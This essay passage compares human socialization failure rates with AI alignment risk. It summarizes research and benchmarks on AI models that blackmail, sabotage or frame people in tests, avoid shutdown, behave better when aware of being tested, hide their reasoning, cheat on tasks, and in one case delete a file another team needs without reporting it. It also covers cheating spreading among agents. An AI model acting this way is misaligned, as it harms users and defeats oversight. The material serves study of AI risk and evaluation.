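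Smaller changes in policing have had mixed effects. Vollaard (2005) compared Dutch police regions between 1996 and 2003 and found that larger increases in police reduced property crime, violence and public nuisance. But Blesse and Diegmann (2018) found no overall effect on crime from a German reform that closed many police stations, though thieves stole fewer bicycles and more cars, and broke into more apartments and basements. These studies fit the evidence from the two cities that enforcement affects the amount and kind of crime, but that most people's honesty doesn't depend on having a police station nearby.

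None of this gives a rate of severe socialization failure. Some of the robbers in Copenhagen and Montreal may have been indifferent to their victims, while others may have been reckless, poor or following a crowd. Many callous people probably stayed home because they had nothing to gain, and others may have acted without being detected. Trolle describes a man who, hoping to inherit, promised three others a large sum to shoot his wealthy father and make it look like a political killing. The attempt failed, and the authorities learned of the plot only after the German surrender. Trolle suspected there were other such plots.

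Both episodes were also too short to show what people would be like without enforcement. The residents had grown up with police and courts, and they kept the morals and habits that these had helped form. Andenaes thought the full effect of weaker punishment might take a generation or more to appear, when the adults had never seen the law enforced.

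## Whether human failure rates tell us anything about AI systems

Human upbringing mostly works, and no other known process has given intelligent minds a concern for people's welfare so often. AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act on the values people want them to have, disagree about what this implies for AI. Some study people for clues about how to train AI. Others think human values depend on inborn drives that AI systems lack, in which case the human failure rate would not be evidence about AI.

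### Upbringing as a reason for optimism

The alignment researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope argue that their field has neglected humans as evidence. Most people come to care about others, so some mechanism must produce this, and researchers could find it and perhaps adapt it. Genes can't encode anyone's particular family and can only set up fairly crude rewards, such as comfort from being held, yet most people end up loving their own parents and children. If crude rewards can lead to real concern for others in people, they might in machines too.

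One reply is that socialization fails in a known share of cases, sometimes even after an ordinary upbringing. For example, about 1% of adults count as psychopaths on Hare's checklists.

Optimists find the variation between people encouraging because it suggests that concern for others can be increased. The most caring person in 1,000 is about as rare as ten coin flips all landing heads, and AI training can select much more strongly than that.

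But people can select only for what they can measure. Suppose a test of concern for others correlates at .3 with real concern, about as well as questionnaires agree with clinical ratings of psychopathy. If test scores and real concern both follow bell curves, the top scorer among 1,000 people will be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean on the test, but on average only about one above the mean in real concern. Anna, the invented finance director, might well get the top score.

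Another difficulty is that people grow up among others who are roughly as strong as they are. They often treat animals, which are much weaker, very badly. Someone who had been able to destroy every opponent since childhood might not have learned to care about anyone. Optimists answer that parents love helpless children and that some people give up meat for the sake of animals, which shows that concern for the powerless is possible, but not that it would be common in a mind with no equals.

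### Byrnes's case against the comparison

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, argues that human decency is a poor guide to artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. Unless someone invents a way to prevent it, he expects such a system to lie, cheat and steal whenever that helps it, and not to care whether anyone lives or dies. His argument has six steps:

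1. An AI that could run a company for years or invent a new science would need some way of finding actions that work, because random actions would almost never succeed.
2. Only two methods are up to this. One is consequentialism, in which a system has goals for the future and searches for actions that achieve them. The other is imitating skilled people.
3. Consequentialist systems are ruthless by default. They include systems built on reinforcement learning, which rewards an AI for good results. Such a system might pursue the goal of making someone happy by drugging them, and a penalty for lying might teach it only to avoid getting caught.
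4. People also plan and learn from rewards, but they evolved social drives that make most of them care about others. Nobody yet knows how to give an AI an equivalent.
5. Language models are milder because they get almost all their abilities from imitating human writing, and most people aren't ruthless.
6. Imitation can't take an AI far beyond what people already know. A superintelligence would therefore have to be consequentialist, whether it grew out of a language model or, as Byrnes thinks more likely, was a new kind of system.

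In the comments, Byrnes says he expects 100% of superintelligences to be ruthless. If he is right, the low human rate reflects a special feature of human brains and does not apply to machines without that feature.

Readers challenged several steps in Byrnes's argument. One asked how he knew that only two methods could work. He replied that if there were another plausible route to superintelligence, many people would be working on it and he would have heard. That is some evidence, but well short of proof. Another reader noted that people often change their minds after a surprise, which is neither imitation nor an obviously dangerous pursuit of goals.

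The fifth step depends on how companies train language models, and they now use much more reinforcement learning than they once did. Byrnes cites research suggesting that reinforcement learning adds little to what models learn from human writing. He also says he would be confused if a system trained by reinforcement learning alone, with no human writing, did not turn out psychopathic.

The longest exchange was about the sixth step. Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans went from the Stone Age to modern industry without any outside teacher, and he doubts that the models could do the same. They would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep, or their errors would pile up. He thinks this would require rewarding ideas for their results, which would gradually override whatever decency the models had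 learned from people.

One reader answered that developers could keep training the models' character throughout, and that the models could check changes against their existing values. People do something similar when they interpret new experiences in light of what they already believe. The reader thought this was more likely than not to keep the models decent. Neither side could cite an AI that had learned on its own for nearly that long.

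People are the most awkward case for Byrnes, since they are consequentialist enough to build a civilization but mostly not ruthless. He accepts that a solution for AI therefore probably exists, but warns that it might require growing up in a human body, among humans, at human speed. Another reader suggested that people evolved real concern for others because others were good at spotting false friends, and that overseers could put AI under similar pressure. Byrnes objected that developers normally write an AI's rewards instead of letting them evolve, and that a clever AI could work out what its overseers were looking for.

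Some readers thought Byrnes was too generous to humans. One put the share of sociopaths at about 10%, far above the measured rates of psychopathy, without giving a source. Others listed wars and atrocities. Byrnes is right that someone who is kind to friends and cruel to enemies is not a sociopath in the usual sense, though such a person would be a dangerous model for an AI.

Twin studies can't settle whether people need inborn social drives, because a drive that everyone shared would not show up in heritability estimates. Evidence from callous children is a better test. Ordinary parenting often works less well for them, which supports Byrnes's view, but warmth and praise seem to help some of them, so learning can partly make up for a weak drive.

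The argument is most convincing for systems that learn only from rewards for results. It is much less certain for systems that first learn from human writing and then from rewards, because the outcome depends on how much of the earlier learning remains.

### Whether safe motives have to be human

Byrnes and the optimists both assume that an AI would need human-like concern for others. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith argues that a safe AI could have quite alien motives. He was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that current training methods will produce strange drives with catastrophic results.

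Carlsmith agrees that strange drives would be disastrous in an AI that remade the world according to its own long-term goals, because even a small flaw in those goals could ruin the result. But he thinks developers should aim for an AI that follows instructions and refuses any chance to deceive people, resist shutdown or seize power. Such an AI needs a dependable aversion to those actions but doesn't have to share humanity's hopes for the future. He compares it to image-recognition software, which makes some mistakes no person would make but is still reliable enough to use.

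Carlsmith also thinks AI training has an advantage over evolution. Natural selection could not make people want to spread their genes as such, because for most of history nobody had the concept. Language models learn what honesty and helpfulness mean early in training, so later training can build on those ideas. He admits that an AI may understand a concept without being motivated by it, much as most psychopaths know moral rules but don't care about them.

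Carlsmith also warns that an AI that refuses one forbidden action may find a harmful alternative that its rules don't cover. It may also pretend to have the right motives during training, and strange motives would make its behavior in new situations harder to predict. He calls relying on such motives in AI smarter than people extremely dangerous, though he is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that it could work.

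If he is right, a count of callous people measures the wrong thing for AI. A system with no feeling for anyone could be safe if it reliably refused to do harm, and sympathy would not guarantee that a system was safe.

The alignment researcher Roger Dearnaley argues that even well-socialized humans are not safe models for a powerful AI. A decent person usually wants to stay alive, puts their own children first and resists having their values changed by force. These traits are not failures of socialization, but in an AI with far more power than any human, they could mean resisting shutdown and favoring its own interests over everyone else's.

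*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* proposes a scientific definition of human values, which an AI could follow instead of copying an individual person. The proposal is an alternative to "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. The essay's objection to extrapolated volition is that nobody knows whether the process would arrive at a single answer. A theory of why humans value things might be more precise, but it would still need a rule for what to do when people's interests conflict.

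In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic applies a similar test to Claude 3 Opus, one of the company's language models. He considers it "a pretty close call" whether the model's extrapolated wishes would be better than a median human's, and says he would probably choose Claude. Yet he remains very worried about future systems, so matching an ordinary person's values would not be enough to reassure him.

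### What developers can do that parents can't

AI systems also lack much of the social enforcement that restrains people. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues) points out that the norms and institutions that govern human behavior don't constrain AI in the same way. The threat of prison or of his neighbors' contempt may deter an accountant from fraud, but neither would deter an AI.

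AI developers have far more control over training than parents have over a childhood. They can train the same starting model twice, change one thing and compare the results. The nearest human equivalent is a pair of identical twins whose parents happen to treat them differently. Developers can also test a model with thousands of invented temptations before anyone uses it, and retrain it if it fails.

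Researchers can look inside an AI system and suppress its awareness of being tested, which psychologists cannot do with a prisoner who is trying to impress an interviewer. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) describes work at Anthropic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which could often tell that it was being tested. When researchers altered its internal activity to suppress this awareness, its rate of misaligned behavior rose from 0% to about 8%.

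That advantage may be shrinking in one respect. Developers often look for bad intentions by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning. This makes methods that examine a model's internal activity more important, and Lindsey's team at Anthropic is putting more work into them.

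Finding a problem also doesn't guarantee a lasting fix. Byrnes warns that if developers train a model until their detector stops finding bad intentions, they may only teach the model to hide them. Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes AI agents that corrected misbehavior in other models, but it does not test whether the corrections would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

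### Experiments on trained values

Parents want a child to be honest in situations that never came up at home, and developers want the same from AI in situations its training didn't cover. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's tests of several ways to achieve this. The tests put a model in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime to reach a goal or avoid being shut down.

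| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Average rate of misconduct in the tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about ethics | about 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of that material | about 1% |
| A much smaller set of advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | about 1% |

Examples of good behavior helped only a little, even though they closely resembled the tests. Adding the reasons for that behavior helped much more. The material in the last row looked quite different from the tests, because a human faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice, but it worked as well as 28 times as much material that resembled them. An important step was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the rate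 of misconduct was 19%.

Training aimed directly at the tests could also give a false impression of success. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios like the tests and almost never blackmailed anyone in them. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on scenarios like the tests. Judging people's values by how they behave when rules are enforced carries the same risk.

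Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs. In one experiment, this combination cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. In related experiments, the benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning for harmlessness. But the models' answers about Claude's beliefs still differed from their answers about their own. This looks like incomplete internalization, though a model's description of its own beliefs may be no more reliable than a psychopath's answers to a questionnaire.

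These results come from a company's tests of its own models, mostly small and medium-sized ones, on a limited set of temptations. Seven months later, Lindsey gave a less encouraging account of Anthropic's wider experience, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. This account is compatible with the earlier results, because Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most obvious training carried over badly. Developers can't yet count on values carrying over to new situations, though they sometimes do.

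Other experiments show how easily a model's apparent character can change for the worse. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) studied psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate others for gain). They first gave 318 people personality questionnaires, moral dilemmas and games involving risk or deceit. Then they trained eight versions of each of seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. Half of the 56 versions were trained to give the most antisocial answers to personality questionnaires, and the rest to give the opposite answers.

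The training sets had only 36 to about 140 questions. Yet the versions trained on all three antisocial traits approved of harmful acts in 44% of dilemmas where even the results did not justify the harm, compared with 22% for the original models. They also told an average of 1.44 selfish lies out of a possible three, up from 1.03. The versions trained on the opposite answers scored lower than the original models on all three traits.

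Lulla and colleagues conclude that the models closely mirrored antisocial people, but the match was only partial. The models trained to be psychopathic scored higher on Machiavellianism than on psychopathy. They also approved of more harm in the dilemmas, but among the human participants, those choices didn't help predict psychopathy once the researchers included measures of empathy. In most of the tests, the models described themselves or chose between written options, so the results don't show what the models would do when given real tasks.

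The researchers caused the misalignment on purpose, so we can't use the experiment to estimate how often it arises by accident. The experiment does show a difference between models and people, since nobody would expect an adult to become callous after practicing answers to 36 questions. A model's good behavior may be much easier to undo than a person's, though the same flexibility makes bad behavior easier to correct.

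### An existence proof and a warning

The human rates support modest optimism about AI. The great majority of humans learn from experience, make long-term plans and still care about other people, which is evidence against the claim that intelligence must be ruthless. But this evidence comes only from minds with human bodies, inborn drives and years of dependence on others, and it doesn't show that any of them would stay decent with unlimited power.

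Some of the ways human socialization fails don't seem to depend on anything peculiar to humans. An AI could also know the rules without caring about people, or behave well only while misbehavior doesn't benefit it. Developers should look for these problems whatever the rate turns out to be.

The human rates can't serve as a forecast for AI, even a pessimistic one. Nor is 1% a minimum for AI just because evolution had millions of years to get human social drives right. Natural selection favors traits that help people leave descendants, and a few callous people may do well among trusting neighbors. Developers who set out to remove callousness might do better than evolution did, or far worse if Byrnes is right that their methods produce ruthlessness by default.

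A psychopathy rate is a share of people, while the 22% blackmail rate for Claude Sonnet 4 is a share of one model's test runs, not of AI systems. A comparable rate for AI would require many separately trained models and a test that they couldn't recognize or fake. Even if none of them failed, researchers would need to test about 300 models to be 95% confident that the failure rate for their kind of training was below 1%. Copies of one model would not count as separate cases.

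## Whether a similar failure rate would be acceptable in powerful AI systems

The human rates can't predict how often AI systems will fail, but people could still use them as a standard for what is acceptable. Societies cope with roughly one psychopath per 100 adults, so perhaps they could also cope with AI systems that fail 1% of the time. That depends heavily on what the 1% refers to.

### What an AI failure rate counts

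A human rate counts separate people. For AI, a 1% failure rate could mean any of the following:

- Each newly trained model has a 1% chance of being defective, and if it is, so is every copy of it.
- One in 100 of the models in use is defective.
- Each model misbehaves on 1% of its tasks.

If developers trained thousands of models independently, the share of models that are defective would be about the same as each model's chance of being defective. But if only five models do most of the world's work, the share of those five that are defective can only be 0%, 20%, 40% and so on, even if each had a 1% chance of being defective.

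Most published failure rates are measured per task. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a test of how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company runs each variant of a scenario five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting this.

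| Model | Runs with cheating | Cheats in a million comparable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | 8,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% | 41,000 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 8.0% | 80,000 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 62.8% | 628,000 |

The last column applies only to tasks like those in the test, and many everyday tasks offer no opportunity to cheat. If only one real task in 100 offered a similar temptation, GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat about 80 times in a million tasks. Real work may also contain temptations that no tester thought of. A household survey can weight its sample to match a country's adults, but nobody has a list of all the tasks people give to AI, so testers can't weight the 25 scenarios the same way.

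The rates are also imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 had the same score as Claude Fable 5.2, and Faisal gives Opus 5.5's confidence interval as 1.2% to 7.8%. An average can hide whether failures are concentrated in one kind of task. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, and so would a model that cheated at random in one run out of 25. Users could avoid the first model's cheating by not giving it that kind of work, but they could never fully rely on the second model.

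The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in hacking exercises where a model must find a hidden string of characters without breaking certain rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested sometimes tried to cheat. The rates ranged from 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, according to the Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). Anthropic's models cheated less than OpenAI's in these exercises, while OpenAI's newer models did best in Gray Swan's tests. The two tests covered different models, so the reversal could come from changes in training or from the tasks. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the AI monitor that looked for cheating may have missed some.

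Most misbehavior by AI agents seems to do little damage. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that users reported in public posts. An AI classifier rated 79% of them negligible or minor and 3.4% severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. If GPT-6.2 Astra's 8,000 cheats had the same mix of severity, about 270 would be severe. This is only a loose illustration because nobody verified the reports, users are probably more likely to report serious incidents, and only 6% of the reports involved this kind of cheating. The collection also can't be used to calculate a failure rate, since it doesn't count the tasks that went well.

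A task rate is even weaker evidence about a model's values. If we judged people by how many fights they started, Martin, the invented brawler, would seem far worse than Anna, the invented finance director who feels no remorse. Similarly, a model that cuts corners on programming tasks might never seriously hurt anyone, while a model that behaved well until it had real power would have a failure rate close to zero. Nobody has measured the chance that a whole model is defective, which matters more for the most dangerous systems.

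### When every copy fails together

Suppose each newly trained model has a 1% chance of being defective, and an organization needs 1,000 AI agents. If it could train all 1,000 independently, it should expect about ten to be defective. The chance of 20 or more defective agents is only about 0.3%.

In practice the organization would run 1,000 copies of one model. The expected number of bad copies is still ten, but there is a 99% chance that none of them is bad and a 1% chance that all of them are.

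| How the 1,000 agents are made | Expected bad agents | Chance of any bad agents | Chance that most are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 independently trained models | 10 | 99.996% | practically zero |
| 10 independently trained models, 100 copies of each | 10 | 9.6% | about 2 in 10 billion |
| 1 model, 1,000 copies | 10 | 1% | 1% |

Copies of a single model will probably cause no trouble at all, so an organization that could easily survive the bad case might reasonably prefer them. But if the model is defective, there are no good agents left to notice, refuse to help or raise the alarm. A psychopath in an office has colleagues who are not psychopaths and can do these things, and human societies depend on this good majority for much of their restraint.

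Using ten models instead of one cuts the chance of a bad majority from 1% to almost nothing only if the models fail independently. But developers train their models on much of the same human writing, with similar methods, and sometimes on each other's outputs. If a tenth of the 1% risk comes from a cause that all ten models share, the chance that all ten fail together is at least 0.1%, about five million times the table's figure for a bad majority. Diversity still helps, because 0.1% is a tenth of the risk from a single model.

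The same problem affects AI systems that check each other's work. If an agent makes a dangerous error once in 100 tasks, and an independent reviewer misses one such error in 100, an error gets through once in 10,000 tasks. If the reviewer is a copy of the agent with the same blind spot, it may miss all of these errors, which would leave the rate at one in 100.

Agents that start out independent can also lead one another to cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Among agents who saw a teammate cheat, 94% also cheated when the cheat had been accepted, and 34% did when an AI reviewer had rejected it. The behavior carried over to new problems where agents had no teammates' work to look at. On these problems, 70% of agents cheated if they had previously seen a cheat accepted, compared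 with 32% if they had seen no earlier work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

A third of agents cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else do it, so the temptation in these experiments was strong. Ordinary work might produce less imitation. But the result resembles the Montreal police strike, when opportunists joined in once others had started looting. A low failure rate for agents working alone may also not hold once they work in teams.

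Human failures can also be correlated. In a society that accepts slavery, most people share the same moral failure, and few object to it. But a single training run could produce similar uniformity across millions of AI agents within days, with no dissenting families or neighboring countries to preserve other values.

### Probability, power and the chance that nothing stops it

A failure rate is only one part of a risk. A rough formula for the rest is:

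expected harm = chance of bad aims × harm it could do unopposed × chance that nothing stops it

The figures below are invented to show how each term matters. Harm is in deaths over one year.

| Case | Chance of bad aims | Deaths if unopposed | Chance nothing stops it | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary person | 1% | 10 | 10% | 0.01 |
| A powerful AI, equally reliable | 1% | 1,000,000 | 10% | 1,000 |
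| The same AI, 100 times as reliable | 0.01% | 1,000,000 | 10% | 10 |
| The powerful AI with no effective checks | 1% | 1,000,000 | 100% | 10,000 |
| A limited AI under close oversight | 1% | 10 | 1% | 0.001 |

The first two rows have the same failure rate, but the powerful AI's expected harm is 100,000 times as high as the person's. The powerful AI would need a failure rate of one in ten million to be no more dangerous than the person. The limited AI is safer than the person, although it is no more trustworthy.

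The formula also shows why 1,000 copies are worse than 1,000 independent agents, even though the expected number of bad agents is ten in both cases. If good agents stop 90% of the bad ones, an average of one bad independent agent will succeed. With copies, there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 are bad and there are no good agents to stop them, so an average of ten will succeed. The true difference is probably larger, because 1,000 agents working together can do things that no single agent could.

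The three terms are connected, and greater ability tends to increase two of them, the harm done and the chance of escaping detection. AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more often. It still warns that the consequences could get worse even if the rate of cheating stays constant, because more capable models may find methods that are harder to detect and more damaging. If a new model cheated equally often but could do ten times as much harm and was twice as likely to go undetected, the expected harm would be 20 times as high, although its score on a cheating test might not change.

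The risk of producing a defective model also grows with each release. If a developer releases 20 models over several years, each with an independent 1% chance of being defective, the chance that at least one is defective is about 18%.

An average can also make very different outcomes look equal. A 1% chance of 100,000 deaths and a certainty of 1,000 deaths have the same expected harm, but many people would think the first deserves more caution, especially if the harm were permanent or could spread to the whole world. A society can learn from 1,000 separate accidents how to prevent the next one, but a single catastrophe could remove its ability to respond.

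### What nuclear power and aviation accept

Other dangerous industries limit both the likelihood and the severity of accidents. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) lists several of these limits. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should occur no more than once per billion flight-hours. At that rate, a fleet that flew 100 million hours a year would average one such failure per decade.

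British nuclear regulators use two limits for the yearly risk that a plant kills a member of the public. Above one in 10,000 the risk is unacceptable, and below one in a million it is broadly acceptable. Between such limits, operators in many industries must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

These limits vary widely, even for accidents of the same size. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, authorities accept yearly probabilities ranging from one in a million to one in 100 billion. British authorities considered a yearly chance of one in 10,000 unacceptable for transporting dangerous goods, while Swiss authorities considered one in a billion unacceptable for fixed installations and tunnels. So modern societies have no single accepted level of risk that AI developers could copy.

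The powerful AI in the table would still exceed all of these limits. With a 1% chance of bad aims and a 10% chance that nothing stops it, its yearly chance of killing a million people is one in 1,000. That is ten times the British limit for transport accidents and a million times the Swiss one, and both limits are for accidents that kill 1,000 people.

Showing that an AI met such a limit would also be much harder. Ruling out a defect rate of 1% takes about 300 independently trained models without a failure, and ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000. Nuclear engineers can't build 30,000 plants to test them, so they break an accident into steps, estimate how often each pump or valve fails, and combine the results. Nobody has comparable figures for the steps by which an AI might acquire bad aims, hide them and escape control. Combining safeguards also helps much less if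 one defect can defeat them all.

### Thresholds for AI

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has long argued that AI developers, like nuclear operators, should have to show that their systems are safe enough before using them. Koessler and her co-authors agree that decisions should be based on limits on risk, but they don't think anyone can yet estimate the risks well enough to rely on those limits alone.

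They recommend an indirect method. A company or regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable, for example how far an AI may raise the yearly chance of a deadly biological attack. It then identifies the ways the AI could contribute to an attack and works out how capable the AI would have to be to push the risk past that limit. The company tests for that level of ability, because abilities are easier to measure than risks. If a model reaches the level, the company must add safeguards or stop.

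Setting the limit early prevents a company from deciding, once a profitable model is ready, that whatever risk it poses must be acceptable. However, the company then has a reason to produce low risk estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies ask different experts about different steps of an attack, so that no expert can aim for a convenient total. They also think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to set the limits, because the public bears the risk.

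Two years later, companies still mostly set their own limits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 developers on 65 criteria taken from established risk management. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, and the median was 18%. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and none stated this as a combination of probability and severity. xAI came fairly close by naming a level of harm (100 deaths or $1 billion in damage), but it set no such level for losing control of an AI.

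California can fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own published policies, which gives them a reason to keep the limits in those policies vague. Some policies also measure risk relative to competitors. Stelling and colleagues point out that this could let the whole industry lower its standards together.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further by requiring a safety margin. The margin should allow for tests that failed to bring out a model's full abilities, later improvements in those abilities, and safeguards that people get around. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that developers often leave out this margin. It also notes that in American aviation the regulator, not each company, sets the acceptable rate of catastrophic accidents.

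None of these policies gives a number that can be compared with the human 1%. Developers can reasonably reply that a made-up probability would be worse than none, since it would look scientific and might reassure people without good reason. But a company accepts some level of risk whenever it releases a model, and without a stated limit outsiders can't tell what that level is.

### The case for accepting human-like rates

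Not every AI system needs near-perfect reliability. An employer who hires 100 people will probably hire a psychopath, but most employers don't test for this because one clerk can do only limited damage. An AI that drafts letters or sorts photographs can do even less. Even Gemini 3.8 Flash might be useful for work that a person can check quickly. AISI considers cheating most dangerous where success is hard to verify or where mistakes have severe consequences, such as in AI safety research and military decisions.

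A human-like failure rate could therefore be tolerable if different organizations use different models, limit their access and watch what they do. But those conditions are hard to maintain, because a business that finds its AI reliable for a year will want to give it access to more accounts and spend less on checking it. Each step may look sensible, but together they could move the system from the last row of the table toward the row with no effective checks.

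Another argument is that the alternative to powerful AI is often a powerful human. If heads of government were no more likely than the general public to be psychopaths, about two of the world's roughly 190 would be psychopaths at any time, and there would be about a 9% chance that a psychopath led at least one of the nine nuclear-armed states. Leaders have modestly more psychopathic traits than the public, which would raise these figures.

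In 2020 David Althaus and Tobias Baumann argued that reducing the influence of malevolent people, meaning those high in traits such as psychopathy, narcissism and sadism, deserves far more attention. Althaus has since added ideological fanaticism as a second danger. He thinks both are worse than ordinary selfishness because malevolent people and fanatics may want others to suffer, and because they resist changing their minds. In a small pilot survey, he found that 22% of religious participants at least tentatively agreed that if hell didn't exist, people should create it to punish sinners. That is far more than the share of people who are psychopaths, but agreeing with a survey question is very different from acting on it.

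Some people are more hopeful about human rulers. They argue that advanced technology would let a ruler make everyone's life good while sacrificing almost nothing, so even a slight preference for helping over harming would be enough. Past rulers never had that choice because they always had to worry about rivals and their own survival. This argument may hold for selfish leaders, but it doesn't address the sadists and fanatics who worry Althaus.

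It would be fair to consider an AI with a 0.5% chance of bad aims better than an official with a 1% chance if the AI replaced only that official and had the same limited powers and checks. But if copies of that AI replaced 1,000 officials, there would be a 0.5% chance that all of them had bad aims at once.

Powerful AI also makes dangerous people more dangerous. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and clerks, some of whom eventually refuse orders or leak secrets. An AI that did their jobs and obeyed every order would remove that restraint, which could be disastrous. An AI that refused orders because of its own values would be safe only if those values were good. Althaus's concern is a strong reason to limit how much power any one person or system holds, but a weaker reason to give that power to AI.

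Refusing or delaying AI could also lead to deaths that AI would have prevented. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would result in six million more deaths. The world has about eight billion people, so on a simple count of lives, a year's delay would be worthwhile only if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. Waiting would therefore be justified if a year of extra safety research lowered the risk from 5% to 4%, but not if the risk were already one in 10,000, because even eliminating it would save fewer lives than would be lost during the delay.

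This calculation leaves out future generations, whose loss would make extinction far worse, and it depends on AI delivering the medical benefits promptly. It also leaves out intermediate options, such as narrow systems that design drugs or read scans. These could provide some of the benefits without the power to do catastrophic harm, and a failure rate like the human one might be acceptable for them.
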